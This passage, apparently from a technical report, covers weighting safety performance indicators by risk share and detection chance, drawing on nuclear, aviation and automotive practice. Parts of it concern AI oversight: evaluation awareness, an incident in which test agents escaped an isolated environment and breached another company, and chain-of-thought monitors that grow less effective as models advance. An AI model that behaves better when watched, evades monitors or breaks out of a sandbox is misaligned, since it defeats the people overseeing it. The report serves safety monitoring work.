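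Every risk-significant system then gets its own performance criteria, usually for reliability or availability. So does any less important system that normally stands idle, such as a backup pump, because it could be broken for months before a test or an emergency revealed the fault. The plant monitors its remaining equipment through plant-wide indicators, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation.

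The criteria for important systems have to protect the assumptions in the plant's risk model. If the model assumes that a system is available 95% of the time, then 95% can be the criterion, and a plant that misses it must look for the cause. In safety case terms, the plant has attached an SPI to a leaf because so much of the argument depends on it. The parallel is limited because a reactor's risk model already contains a number for each system, and most safety cases have no such model.

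The NRC proposed broad changes to its reactor rules in 2026. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) summarises 17 key provisions from a proposal unveiled in July, and the maintenance rule is not among them. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported in September on proposed changes that would also apply to existing plants, so anyone relying on the thresholds should check the current text.

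Jaradat and Punnekkat apply the same reasoning to a safety case, using automated guided vehicles in a factory as their example. Designers often take component failure rates from handbooks, and nobody can monitor every component to check these rates. Jaradat and Punnekkat therefore rank the components by risk achievement worth and discuss the ranking with the system's engineers, who may remove a highly ranked component whose failure rate is well established or add one that the ranking missed.

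For each component that remains, they calculate the highest failure rate at which the whole system would still meet its safety requirement. The control system in their example could fail about eight and a half times as often as assumed before reaching that limit. They record the limit in a "safety contract" that points to the relevant parts of the fault tree and the safety argument, so engineers know which claims to reopen if the observed rate exceeds it. If two components are equally important, the one with the smaller margin between its assumed rate and its limit should get a monitor first.

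### Two relaxed barriers on a runway

Denney and Pai's taxiing example shows how an assumption can become more important while a vehicle operates without incident. An aircraft steers itself along a wet runway at dusk, at 25 knots and in poor visibility. A neural network estimates its position from optical sensors, and the danger is a runway excursion, where the aircraft runs off the side. The diagram shows two possible causes, a controller malfunction and centreline markings that the sensors can't detect. Several barriers are meant to prevent an excursion, including a failover that disengages the neural network when it becomes unreliable, and emergency braking as a last resort.

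Before launch, the failover works in 24 of 32 tests, or 75%, and the estimated chance of obscured markings is 5%. Combining these with figures for the other barriers, the model gives a probability of an excursion of 1.60 in 100,000.

The operator then relaxes the failover so that aircraft clear the runway faster. Over the next ten taxi operations, the failover misses its original requirement four times. Denney and Pai insist that the metric keep counting against the original requirement, because otherwise it would not show the effect of the change. They pool the new results with the old, which lowers the failover's estimated reliability to 30 out of 42, or 71%. They also infer that the markings must have been obscured on those four occasions, since the failover can fail only when it is used. That raises the estimate for obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%, and the probability of an excursion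 becomes 2.39 in 100,000.

Dividing the new probability by the approved one gives a risk ratio of 1.49. The relaxed barrier explains less than half of the rise, since the failover's chance of failing rose by about a seventh and the chance of obscured markings by a third. The two updates are also hard to reconcile. If the failover worked in the other six operations, something must have triggered it then too, and counting obscured markings in all ten operations would raise the ratio to about two. Denney and Pai offer the numbers only as an illustration, and the method doesn't depend on them.

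The excursion stays in the "low" class of the risk matrix, the coarse table of categories that aviation uses to classify risks, so the operator might conclude that the relaxed failover is acceptable. If the operator then relaxes emergency braking as well, so that it works about 96% of the time, the estimate rises to about 2.4 in 10,000, which is 15 times the approved value and exceeds the safety target.

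Every route to an excursion in the example passes through emergency braking, so the risk is proportional to the chance that braking fails. A tenfold increase to 4% implies that this chance was previously about 0.4%. Braking has the same role as the shared survey in the two-line argument, and a small loss there raises the risk far more than a larger loss in a barrier that guards only one route. On a dashboard, though, braking's 96% looks much better than the failover's 71%.

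The operator would probably not find out from accidents. At 2.4 in 10,000, the operator has a 79% chance of completing a thousand such operations without an excursion. Denney and Pai call this gradual, unnoticed loss of margin "practical drift", and they propose tracking the risk ratio over time and treating a rising trend as a warning of it. They also plan to compare the ratios that result from changing individual barriers, which would in effect rank the barriers by importance.

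### Why the heavy leaves stay unmonitored

Companies rarely start with the metrics that cover the most risk. They tend to start with data they already have, collected for another purpose, as the shuttle company would with set A. These data are mostly about the company's own parts and procedures, because no component or department produces records about pedestrians and streets.

The result is worse than choosing leaves at random. A component usually has good data because engineers have studied it for years, which also makes it less likely to fail unnoticed. Adding a metric to such a component therefore gives less protection than the same effort spent elsewhere, but it raises the count of monitored assumptions by the same amount.

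Reusing data is fine in itself. The NRC encourages plants to satisfy the maintenance rule with tests they already run, as far as practicable. But a plant first decides which systems matter and only then looks for existing tests that could monitor them. The shuttle company could follow the same order by asking people to estimate risk shares before they see a list of the available data.

Even the importance measures have a version of this bias, because they can rank only events that someone has put into the model with a probability. Hardware with a handbook failure rate is always ranked, while "the operating area stays as characterised" may never be. NUMARC 93-01 also tells plants to remove operator errors and initiating events from two of the rankings, since maintenance can't prevent them. That is reasonable for a rule about maintenance, but a shuttle company that did the same would leave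 the remote operators (L4) and new roads (L2) out of those rankings. Starting from events that could defeat the argument, as Hawkins and Ryan Conmy do, keeps such leaves in the analysis.

Safety cases for AI models have a particularly heavy leaf of this kind. Much of their evidence comes from evaluations in which the model, for example, refuses harmful requests or fails to complete dangerous tasks. Each result supports a claim about real use only if the model behaves in use as it did when tested. An argument with fifty evaluation results and this one assumption has 51 leaves, so a count gives the assumption a weight of about 2%, even though none of the fifty results would support a claim about real use if it were false.

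The assumption can fail because users do things that testers didn't think of. It can also fail because a model recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. That is a single run, and a model that recognises a test may not behave differently. But if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind will not reveal the problem, however many leaves they add to the argument.

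Metrics for this assumption are hard to build for the same reason as metrics for L1. An operator can easily log response times, error rates and refusal rates. But to learn whether the model behaves as it did in testing, someone has to review and judge samples of real use, and Lee and colleagues point out that many AI systems have no stable ground truth to judge against. Evaluators often have to compare the system with an existing one or use proxies such as expert consensus.

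Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find a similar gap in the published work on safety cases for the most capable AI models. They argue that much of it presents a model as safe because the developer found no problems when deciding whether to release it, and gives little detail on evidence from the rest of the model's life. They contrast this with aircraft engines, where a bird-strike test is one step in an argument that also covers design decisions made years earlier. Their criticism concerns published proposals and sketches, which may differ from what developers do in-house. Some of those proposals mention monitoring after release, but seldom in enough detail to show which assumption a given metric would test.

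## Testing whether each metric would notice a failed assumption

Count coverage gives a leaf full credit once it has a metric, even if that metric would almost always stay within its threshold after the leaf became false. In the invented shuttle, the metric for L9 (staff training is current) might only read expiry dates from the personnel database. It would flag a lapsed certificate the same day. But if an instructor signed certificates without teaching the course, every date would look fine, and L9 would still raise set A's score from 70% to 80%.

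### Detection chance, false alarms and delay

Detection chance is the probability that a leaf's metric crosses its threshold in time to act if the leaf becomes false. A false alarm occurs when the metric crosses its threshold while the leaf is still true. Detection delay is the time between the leaf becoming false and the metric crossing its threshold.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) studies monitors that check a language model's text as the model writes it. It defines the false alarm risk as the probability of an alarm at any step of a safe text, and the missed detection risk as the probability of no alarm at any step of an unsafe text. Error rates for SPIs should also cover a whole period, such as a year, because a weekly metric has 52 chances a year to raise a false alarm. If the chance of a false alarm is 2% each week, independent of other weeks, the chance of at least one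 in a year is 65%.

For a metric that counts bad events, anyone can estimate these probabilities from the threshold, the exposure and the size of the failure. Let *n* be the number of occasions in the exposure, *p* the probability of a bad event on each, and *c* the number of events that triggers the alarm. If the occasions are independent:

alarm probability = 1 − Σ C(*n*, *j*) · *p*ʲ · (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* = 0, 1, …, *c* − 1

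Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* occasions out of *n*. If *p* has the value that the safety case assumes, the formula gives the false alarm probability. If *p* is worse than that, the formula gives the chance of an alarm within one exposure, which is the detection chance if the company can wait that long.

A metric for L1 (pedestrian detection) shows why the size of the failure matters. In the invented example, staff review footage of 1,000 pedestrian encounters each month. The software missed 2 pedestrians per 1,000 in testing, and the metric raises an alarm at 5 misses.

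| Actual misses per 1,000 (invented example) | Chance of an alarm in one month |
|---|---|
| 2, as in testing | 5% (false alarm) |
| 4 | 37% |
| 6 | 72% |
| 10 | 97% |

L1's detection chance therefore depends on how much the miss rate rises and, just as much, on how many encounters staff review. In the first month, the metric would probably not detect a doubled miss rate but would almost certainly detect a fivefold rise. If staff could review only 250 encounters a month, an alarm set at two misses would detect a tripled rate 44% of the time and raise a false alarm 9% of the time. Setting the alarm at three misses would cut false alarms to 1% but detection to 19%.

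Engineers who inspect aircraft and other structures for damage have long dealt with this by plotting the probability of detecting a flaw against its size. They often summarise the curve by the flaw size that an inspection finds 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. A safety case could similarly state the smallest failure that each metric would catch 90% of the time. For the review of 1,000 encounters, that is about 8 misses per 1,000, or four times the rate in testing.

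A detection chance also means little without the false alarm probability, because a metric that is in violation every week has a detection chance of 100% and is useless. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) explains that a lower threshold raises both probabilities, so engineers can compare two inspection methods only if their false alarm probabilities are equal.

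### Waiting for a runway excursion

Metrics that count the most serious events are usually the slowest to reveal a failed assumption. For the self-taxiing aircraft, Denney and Pai convert a safety target of at most one runway excursion per million taxi operations directly into an indicator.

Suppose the true rate is ten times the assumed rate, at one in 100,000, and the fleet makes 10,000 taxi operations a year. (These two figures and the arithmetic below are not Denney and Pai's.) The expected number of excursions in a year is 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or about 9.5%. In about nine years out of ten, the operator would see no excursions even though the assumption was wrong by a factor of ten.

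Waiting longer helps only slowly, since a 50% chance of seeing an excursion takes about 69,000 operations, or seven years, and a 95% chance takes thirty years. The indicator allows one excursion, so only a second would violate it. The chance of two in the same year is about 0.5%, and this fleet would need a century to complete the full exposure of a million operations.

A year without events also rules out very little. Seeing no events in *N* operations is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any rate up to about 3/*N*. For 10,000 operations, that is 3 in 10,000, or 300 times the target.

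The first excursion is still reason enough to investigate without waiting for a second, because it is about ten times as likely in a given year at the worse rate as at the assumed one (9.5% against 1%). Pooling data with other operators would shorten the wait, but only if their aircraft and runways are similar enough. Otherwise the operator has to monitor something that happens more often.

### A barrier with enough failures to count

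One such event is a failure of the failover barrier. Denney and Pai's indicator allows at most 2 failures in 10 demands, a limit they derived from the barrier's 75% success rate in testing. Because that estimate came from only 32 tests, it has a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points. To be cautious, they set the minimum success rate one standard deviation higher, at about 83%, which 8 successes in 10 roughly matches.

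Denney and Pai do not calculate how often this indicator would raise an alarm, but the formula above gives the rate. If the barrier's success rate falls to 60%, the indicator raises an alarm in 83% of its ten-demand windows. But it also raises a false alarm in 47% of windows when the barrier still succeeds 75% of the time, as it did in testing. False alarms are this common because the cautious threshold requires better performance in service than the barrier showed in testing.

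| Alarm rule | Alarm if success is still 75% (false alarm) | Alarm if success falls to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more failures in 10 demands (Denney and Pai) | 47% | 83% |
| 4 or more in 10 | 22% | 62% |
| 5 or more in 10 | 8% | 37% |
| 33 or more in 100 | 4% | 94% |

With ten demands, no threshold separates the good barrier from the bad one. The relaxed failover failed four times in ten operations, which violates the indicator but is fairly weak evidence on its own. An unchanged barrier would fail at least four times in 22% of windows, and one that works 60% of the time would do so in 62%, so this result is less than three times as likely with the worse barrier.

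A hundred demands separate the two much better, but they take ten times as long to collect. In one of Denney and Pai's illustrations, a tenth of all taxi operations take place in the conditions of their example, and the runway markings are obscured in 5% of those operations. If only obscured markings triggered the failover, a fleet with 10,000 operations a year would have about 50 demands a year. Collecting ten would take about ten weeks, and collecting a hundred would take about two years.

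The operator could therefore use both rules. Three failures in ten would prompt an engineer to look at the logs, which takes little effort, while 33 in a hundred would lead the operator to reopen the safety case. Only the second rule would be the SPI, because a violated SPI falsifies its claim.

### How confidence grows with data

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, make the amount of data an explicit part of the confidence in a claim. Subjective Logic is a calculus for uncertain beliefs. It describes an opinion about a claim by three numbers that add up to one. If *r* observations support the claim and *s* count against it:

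- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)
- uncertainty = *W* / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

The constant *W* sets how quickly evidence reduces the uncertainty, and is usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false. Ten observations leave an uncertainty of 2/12, or 0.167, and a thousand leave 0.002. Two metrics that have never been in violation look identical on a dashboard and in a count, but one that has barely started collecting data would have a higher uncertainty.

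In the example, a driving function has to recognise construction zones, and one claim is that its software detects traffic cones well enough. In testing, the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.7%. That gives a belief of 0.956 and an uncertainty of only 0.0008. Herd and colleagues consider this uncertainty too low because nobody knows exactly how good the test data were, so they add some by hand.

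The SPI evaluates camera frames in windows of ten. A frame counts as a violation if the software misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. At the end of each window, the method updates the opinion about the claim. It first merges the new evidence with the old, which lowers the uncertainty, and then moves belief into disbelief in proportion to the violations. Confidence therefore rises gradually over a run of windows without violations but drops at once when there is one.

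Herd and colleagues chose this rule over a standard Bayesian update because they want a violation to matter immediately. Adding a window with three violations to the 2,440 test results would lower the success rate only from 95.7% to 95.6%. But the rule's result is no longer a probability that follows from the data, so it is better for spotting a change than for estimating risk.

The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scene the software misdetected several cones, probably because some hid others. Confidence in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly, and by the end of the run the opinion was more certain than at the start but less favourable. The method also behaved as intended in three further runs. Repeated violations turned uncertainty into disbelief, and a drive without violations strengthened belief. Much of the uncertainty remained after a short night drive because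 it produced so few observations.

These runs show that the arithmetic responds in the right direction, but not that the SPI would detect a real decline. The threshold of half the cones is loose for a claim of 95.7%. If each frame showed four cones and the software missed them independently, only about one frame in twelve would be in violation after the miss rate tripled to 13%. Four windows in ten would contain no violation, and in those windows the rule would raise confidence in a claim that had become false. Consecutive frames show the same cones, so real misses would cluster and the exact figures would differ.

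The simulator also supplied the true position of every cone. A vehicle on the road doesn't have that information, so a real version of this SPI would face the same difficulty as a metric for L1. Herd and colleagues say that the method depends on accurate data collection and on well-chosen thresholds, which may take extensive tuning. A metric can also have low uncertainty and still measure the wrong thing. A thousand logged calls would leave the shuttle's claim about remote operators with an uncertainty of 0.002, even if the log recorded only when each operator picked up.

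### What false alarms cost

If a metric produces too many false alarms, the company eventually raises the alarm threshold or stops responding, and either way it becomes less likely to notice a failed assumption. The company should therefore work out at the outset how many false alarms it can tolerate.

*RESCUE* (2026) answers that question for robots controlled by AI models. When the monitor predicts a failure, the robot stops, resets and tries again. On one combination of robot model and benchmark, the monitor caught 88% of failures, which would look excellent in a report. But it also stopped 7.25% of the attempts that would have succeeded, although its threshold was set for 5%. Given how often the robot failed and how long attempts took, stopping on every alarm was worthwhile only if this false alarm rate stayed below 1.01%. With a second model, the monitor caught 52% of failures, and its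 false alarm rate was 7.04% against a limit of 0.45%.

These limits apply to lost time on a robot task. A shuttle company would accept many more false alarms to avoid hitting a pedestrian, but it would calculate its limits the same way, from how often the leaf becomes false, how much disruption a false alarm causes, and how much harm a timely response prevents.

Adding metrics makes the problem worse. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a data centre in space with 100,000 sensor channels, each tested once a second, for a total of 8.64 billion tests a day. To limit purely statistical false alerts to one every ten days, the operator has to set each threshold almost seven standard deviations from the normal reading.

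Such thresholds can hide faults that develop slowly. If successive readings are independent, a fault that shifts a reading by two standard deviations would take about two weeks on average to cross the threshold. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the same fault would show up within seconds, but the 100,000 healthy channels would produce about 270 false alerts every second. The proposed remedy combines hard limits on single channels, to catch immediate dangers, with comparisons across the whole fleet, to catch slow decline. According to the same source, designers should judge sensors by their detection curve, not by channel count alone.

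The advice applies almost unchanged to the percentage of monitored assumptions. If staff can handle only a fixed number of alarms, each new metric raises the percentage but forces the company to make the other metrics less sensitive or leave some alarms unanswered.

Repeated checks of one metric also add to the chance of a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor for a learned function that is supposed to prove that a system stays within safe limits. As long as the function is valid, the probability of any alarm during an episode stays below a chosen value, however often the monitor checks. A company without such a method can divide the allowed chance among its checks. For example, to keep a weekly SPI's chance of a false alarm below 5% a year, it can set the threshold so that each week's chance is about 0.1%. It should then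 recalculate the detection chance, because the stricter threshold lowers it.

### Alarms that come too late

A metric needs to detect a failed assumption while the company can still prevent the harm. For L2 (the operating area stays as characterised), a monthly survey of the invented district would certainly find a new school. But if the school opens at a random time, the next survey comes 15 days later on average, and if staff then take ten days to compare the results with the safety case, the average delay is 25 days. If the main danger lies in the first weeks of term, the chance of detecting the school in time is low.

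Ratiu and colleagues point out that the time a company has to collect, analyse and respond to violations depends on its fleet's exposure. Fifty shuttles on the new school's route would pass as many children in a day as one shuttle would in fifty days. An SPI that was fast enough for a pilot project may therefore be too slow after the fleet expands, even though the metric and the count of monitored leaves haven't changed. One of the objections Ratiu and colleagues list to their own argument is that even leading indicators may not give staff enough time before losses occur.

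People can also fail to act in time after an alarm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. At least one metric had worked, but the chance that an alarm would lead to action was low.

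OpenAI has since set itself deadlines in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags concerning activity. If the people on call cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This default also puts the burden of proof on those who want the activity to continue. The equivalent for the invented shuttle would be to withdraw it from a street after an unexplained alarm until the engineers justified its return.

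### Metrics that drift away from the claim

A metric can also lose its connection to the claim while the data keep arriving. Many SPIs measure a proxy, something easier to observe that usually changes when the claim stops being true. The shuttle company might have checked, before launch, that operators understand a scene within three seconds of accepting a call. If a new control-room layout later puts more video feeds on each screen, the time operators need to understand a scene could double without changing the logged response time. The response time would then be a weaker proxy for the claim, even though it was measured as precisely as before.

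Updates to the monitored system have the same effect. UL 4600 requires developers to consider whether a software update means the SPIs need updating too, and to record which configuration each SPI's data came from. Without that record, a year without violations under an old version would still count as evidence for a claim about the new one.

AI developers face an extreme form of the problem because the system being tested may itself change how the test works. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* calls its measurements proxies and warns that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognize as artificial. Counterintuitively, OpenAI found that some models that often reason about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The tests were still somewhat useful, since models that did better on them also tended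 to do better in real use.

A company can guard against this by recording the evidence that linked each proxy to its claim, then rechecking that link at intervals and after every relevant change. For example, someone could sit with the remote operators for a day each quarter and time how long they take to understand a scene.

### Finding out whether a metric works

The calculations so far assume that the bad event would be recorded correctly, so someone also has to test the metric itself. Alarms alone show which failures the metric caught, but not how many it missed, so the tests need cases in which the tester already knows that the leaf is false.

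In a replay, a team runs recorded data from past incidents through the metric to check whether and when it would have raised an alarm. In July 2026, OpenAI described using new safeguards in a replay of a small set of internal episodes in which a model had pursued misaligned actions, meaning actions its developers did not intend. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

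The company later also replayed the July break-in. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the new system alerted the security team in the replay about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, notes that the company did this reconstruction itself and that no independent validation has been published.

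Replaying an old incident tends to make a metric look better than it is, because the people who built the new version usually know the incident. It also can't test the metric on failures that have not happened yet. A live case is better evidence. Business Today reports that in September a model in training reached the internet through a misconfiguration, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This single case does not show how many others went unflagged.

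Injected faults fill part of that gap. The tester makes a leaf false on purpose, under safe conditions, and checks whether the alarm goes off. For the invented shuttle, the tester could put an expired certificate in the personnel database, withhold a map update from one parked vehicle, or drive past dummies in winter coats on a closed course. If the staff who answer alarms don't know about the test, it measures the whole process, from detecting the fault to responding to the alarm. OpenAI's incident report mentions a version of this, in which automated probes regularly test whether the company's controls work.

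The number of injected faults limits what the tester can conclude. If a metric catches 10 out of 10, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. If it catches 59 out of 59, that lower limit rises to about 95%. Injected faults are also usually cleaner than real ones, so these figures are best-case estimates for real faults.

Simulation can cover many sizes of failure with little effort. *Sensitivity and Early Detection of Bayesian Causal Impact Models for Marketing Interventions* (2026) uses a procedure that transfers well to other fields. It takes data on normal performance, reduces the outcome by a known amount, and applies an alarm rule based on the share of days on which the result falls below the predicted range. Repeating this many times gives the probability of an alarm for each combination of reduction, confidence level and number of days allowed. The shuttle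 company could do the same with a year of call logs, lengthening the recorded response times by one, two or five seconds and counting how often the SPI goes into violation within a week.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) reports three measures, computed on a test dataset, for monitors that can block an output, such as one that rejects an unreliable reading during an automatic landing. Safety gain is the benefit from using the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains with it in place, and availability cost is the harm it does to normal operation. Residual hazard is especially useful in a safety case because it measures the danger from what the monitor misses.

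Reviewers can test a metric on live data by checking a random sample of the cases in which it raised no alarm and counting the failures. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has its second monitoring layer review a random 5% of the traffic that the first layer does not flag. If that review found two real problems, the best estimate would be 40 in all the unflagged traffic. The estimate would be rough because it rests on only two cases, and it would include only problems that the second layer can recognise. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current traffic, tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system.

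### More monitoring of a model that is harder to monitor

In OpenAI's published account of its own monitoring, breadth and sensitivity moved in opposite directions. The company's latest models write out a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer or act. A second system can read that text for signs that the model intends to deceive or do something forbidden. Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this is a promising way to oversee AI systems, but that it misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

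Before the July incident, OpenAI had concentrated this monitoring on internal coding work, and its misalignment monitors were not running on the evaluations where the break-in began. The August incident report sets the goal of covering all workloads in which a model is connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, says that OpenAI had added misalignment monitoring to all external use of the model that involves tools, and that this required significant computing power. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also monitored all internal deployments that use tools.

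The September overview also reports that Astra's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, so it is closely related to detection chance. A count of monitored workloads rose when OpenAI connected its monitors to Astra, but that count could not reflect the decline in monitorability.

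How much sensitivity OpenAI lost in practice is uncertain. The findings come largely from tests in which evaluators instructed the model to avoid detection, and OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Lower monitorability combined with better behaviour could still mean fewer unnoticed violations. Extending monitoring to previously unmonitored workloads is also a gain, since violations there had no chance of being detected.

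The trend may continue, though. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. It studied how training and design choices affect two indirect measures of monitorability. It concluded that, although both measures are imperfect, together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. A safety case that claims "we would detect serious misbehaviour" therefore needs a new estimate of the detection chance for each model, even if the monitoring system and the list of workloads haven't changed.

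## Computing a risk-weighted coverage score

Risk-weighted coverage combines the two quantities that count coverage ignores. Each leaf earns credit equal to its risk share multiplied by its detection chance, and the score is the sum of these credits. With *rᵢ* for the risk share of leaf *i* and *dᵢ* for its detection chance:

*S* = *r*₁*d*₁ + *r*₂*d*₂ + … + *rₙdₙ*

A leaf without a metric has a detection chance of zero, so it adds nothing to *S*. The risk shares add up to 1, so *S* lies between 0 and 1. *S* estimates the share of the expected harm from unnoticed failed assumptions that the company would have a chance to prevent.

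### The score for the two monitoring sets

Suppose every metric in set A of the invented shuttle example has a detection chance of 0.9, and both metrics in set B have a detection chance of 0.6. The gap is plausible because a brake sensor records every stop, while staff can review only some of the footage.

| Monitoring set (invented example) | Count coverage | Risk share of monitored leaves | Detection chance | Risk-weighted coverage |
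|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: L3 to L10 | 80% | 35% | 0.9 | 0.315 |
| B: L1 and L2 | 20% | 65% | 0.6 | 0.39 |

Set A, which monitors 80% of the assumptions, scores lower than the set that monitors 20%. It would score lower even if its metrics caught every failure, because its eight leaves hold only 35% of the risk, which caps its score at 0.35.

Set B's lead is modest, though. Based on the estimates behind the risk shares, the company would expect 0.01 serious injuries a month if it monitored nothing, or about one every eight years. If a timely alarm always prevented the harm, monitoring set A would lengthen that interval to about twelve years, and monitoring set B would lengthen it to about fourteen.

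The individual terms of *S* show how much monitoring each leaf adds to the score. L1 (pedestrian detection) contributes 0.40 × 0.6 = 0.24 to set B, while L10 (logs) contributes 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 to set A. Adding the L1 metric to set A would raise its score from 0.315 to 0.555. *S* also rises when a second metric on a leaf catches failures that the first misses, whereas count coverage stays the same. If a second L1 metric independently caught half of all L1 failures, the chance of missing one would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, and set B's score would rise to 0.47.

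Because *S* is a ratio, it can improve while the shuttle becomes more dangerous. Suppose a new supplier's brake parts make L3 three times as likely to become false. Set A monitors braking well, so its score rises from 0.315 to about 0.41. But the harm that set A would fail to prevent rises too, from 0.00685 to 0.00705 serious injuries a month. Anyone who tracks *S* over time therefore also needs the total expected harm.

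### Splitting and merging under the weighted score

Splitting a leaf leaves *S* unchanged if the parts' risk shares add up to the original share and every part has the original detection chance. For parts with shares *s*₁ to *sₖ*:

*s*₁*d* + *s*₂*d* + … + *sₖd* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *sₖ*)*d* = *rd*

Splitting braking (L3) into five parts of 2% each still gives 5 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.09. Splitting L1 into eight parts, which reversed the two sets' ranking by count, leaves set B's risk-weighted score at 0.39.

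Sometimes the detection chance does differ between the parts. If the L1 metric caught 80% of failures by day but only 20% at night, and the risk were equal in both, L1 would contribute 0.20 instead of 0.24, and the score would fall because the company had learned how its metric performs by day and at night.

Changing a leaf's total share when splitting it is a mistake. If an engineer splits L3 into five, gives each part the original 10% and then rescales all the weights to add up to 100%, set A's score jumps to 0.48. Giving every new leaf an equal weight by default has a similar effect, because each split then adds to the total weight of the leaf the engineer split.

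Merging leaves more room for error. If an engineer merges L2 (operating area) with L5 (map updates), the new leaf has a share of 30%. The map metric would almost never detect a new school, so the merged leaf's detection chance should be the weighted average of 0 and 0.9, which is 0.15. Copying the map metric's 0.9 to the merged leaf would raise set A's score to 0.54. *S* therefore doesn't prevent this kind of inflation, but the inflation depends on a specific number, 0.9, which an assessor can check by withholding news of a road change and seeing whether the alarm goes off.

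### How engineers score hardware diagnostics

Hardware engineers have used a weighted score of this kind for decades. IEC 61508, the general international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, defines diagnostic coverage as the share of dangerous failures that a system's built-in tests detect, measured by failure rate:

diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures

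Engineers usually state these rates in FIT (failures per billion hours of operation). The standard classifies coverage from 60% to just under 90% as low, from 90% to just under 99% as medium, and 99% or more as high.

ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, uses the single-point fault metric. A single-point fault can violate a safety goal by itself and has no safety mechanism to catch it. A residual fault is the portion of a fault that an existing mechanism misses.

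single-point fault metric = 1 − (rate of single-point and residual faults / rate of all faults in the safety-related hardware)

The target depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Engineers assign a level to each safety goal based on how severe the harm could be, how often the vehicle is in the situation, and how easily people could control it.

| Integrity level | Target for the single-point fault metric |
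|---|---|
| ASIL A | none |
| ASIL B | at least 90% (recommended) |
| ASIL C | at least 97% |
| ASIL D | at least 99% |

Both metrics weight faults by their rate and ignore the number of failure modes, the ways a part can fail. For example, a controller might have ten dangerous failure modes, nine occurring at 1 FIT each and the tenth at 91 FIT, along with 100 FIT of harmless faults. Any of the ten would violate the safety goal if nothing caught it.

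| Diagnostics (invented controller) | Failure modes with a diagnostic | Diagnostic coverage | Single-point fault metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every failure in the nine rare modes | 9 of 10 | 9% | 54.5% |
| Catch 90% of failures in the common mode | 1 of 10 | 82% | 91% |

The first design has a diagnostic for nine times as many failure modes as the second but would miss 91% of dangerous failures. The second design meets the ASIL B target, although nearly a fifth of its dangerous failures go undetected, because the denominator includes harmless faults, which raises its score. A leaf whose failure does no harm can't inflate *S* this way, since its risk share is zero.

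*S* adds harms of different severity, such as a minor injury from a worn tyre and a death at a crossing, into one total. In ISO 26262, severity is part of the target instead, and the hardware metrics are calculated separately for each safety goal. This separation makes it harder for good results on one hazard to hide poor results on another.

### Why assumptions are harder to weight

To calculate these metrics, an engineer lists each component's failure rate, divides it among the failure modes, marks the modes that would violate the safety goal, and enters the coverage of any diagnostic. *Quantification of Plausibility Cross-checks in Safety Related Control System Architecture Design* (Williams, 2019) presents a way to do this early enough in a project to compare candidate designs before choosing one, and applies it to systems such as a battery management system and a fuel cell controller.

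These early comparisons are possible because most of the inputs already exist. Handbooks list failure rates, and ISO 26262 gives typical coverage values of 60%, 90% or 99% for common kinds of diagnostic.

No comparable failure data exist for most assumptions in a safety case. A handbook can draw on millions of nearly identical resistors, but only one district has this shuttle. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) similarly note that surveys have established baseline reliability figures for components in some industries, but that such data are not generally available for how well a kind of evidence supports a kind of claim. The usual substitute is expert judgement, and they found no substantial evidence that the resulting numbers were trustworthy enough.

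### Placing indicators where experts are unsure

One published method uses experts' confidence in each leaf instead of an estimate of harm. *From Uncertainty Representation to Safety Performance Monitoring for Operational Safety Assurance* (Laxman, Jiby and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on construction zone assist, a feature that guides an automated vehicle through roadworks.

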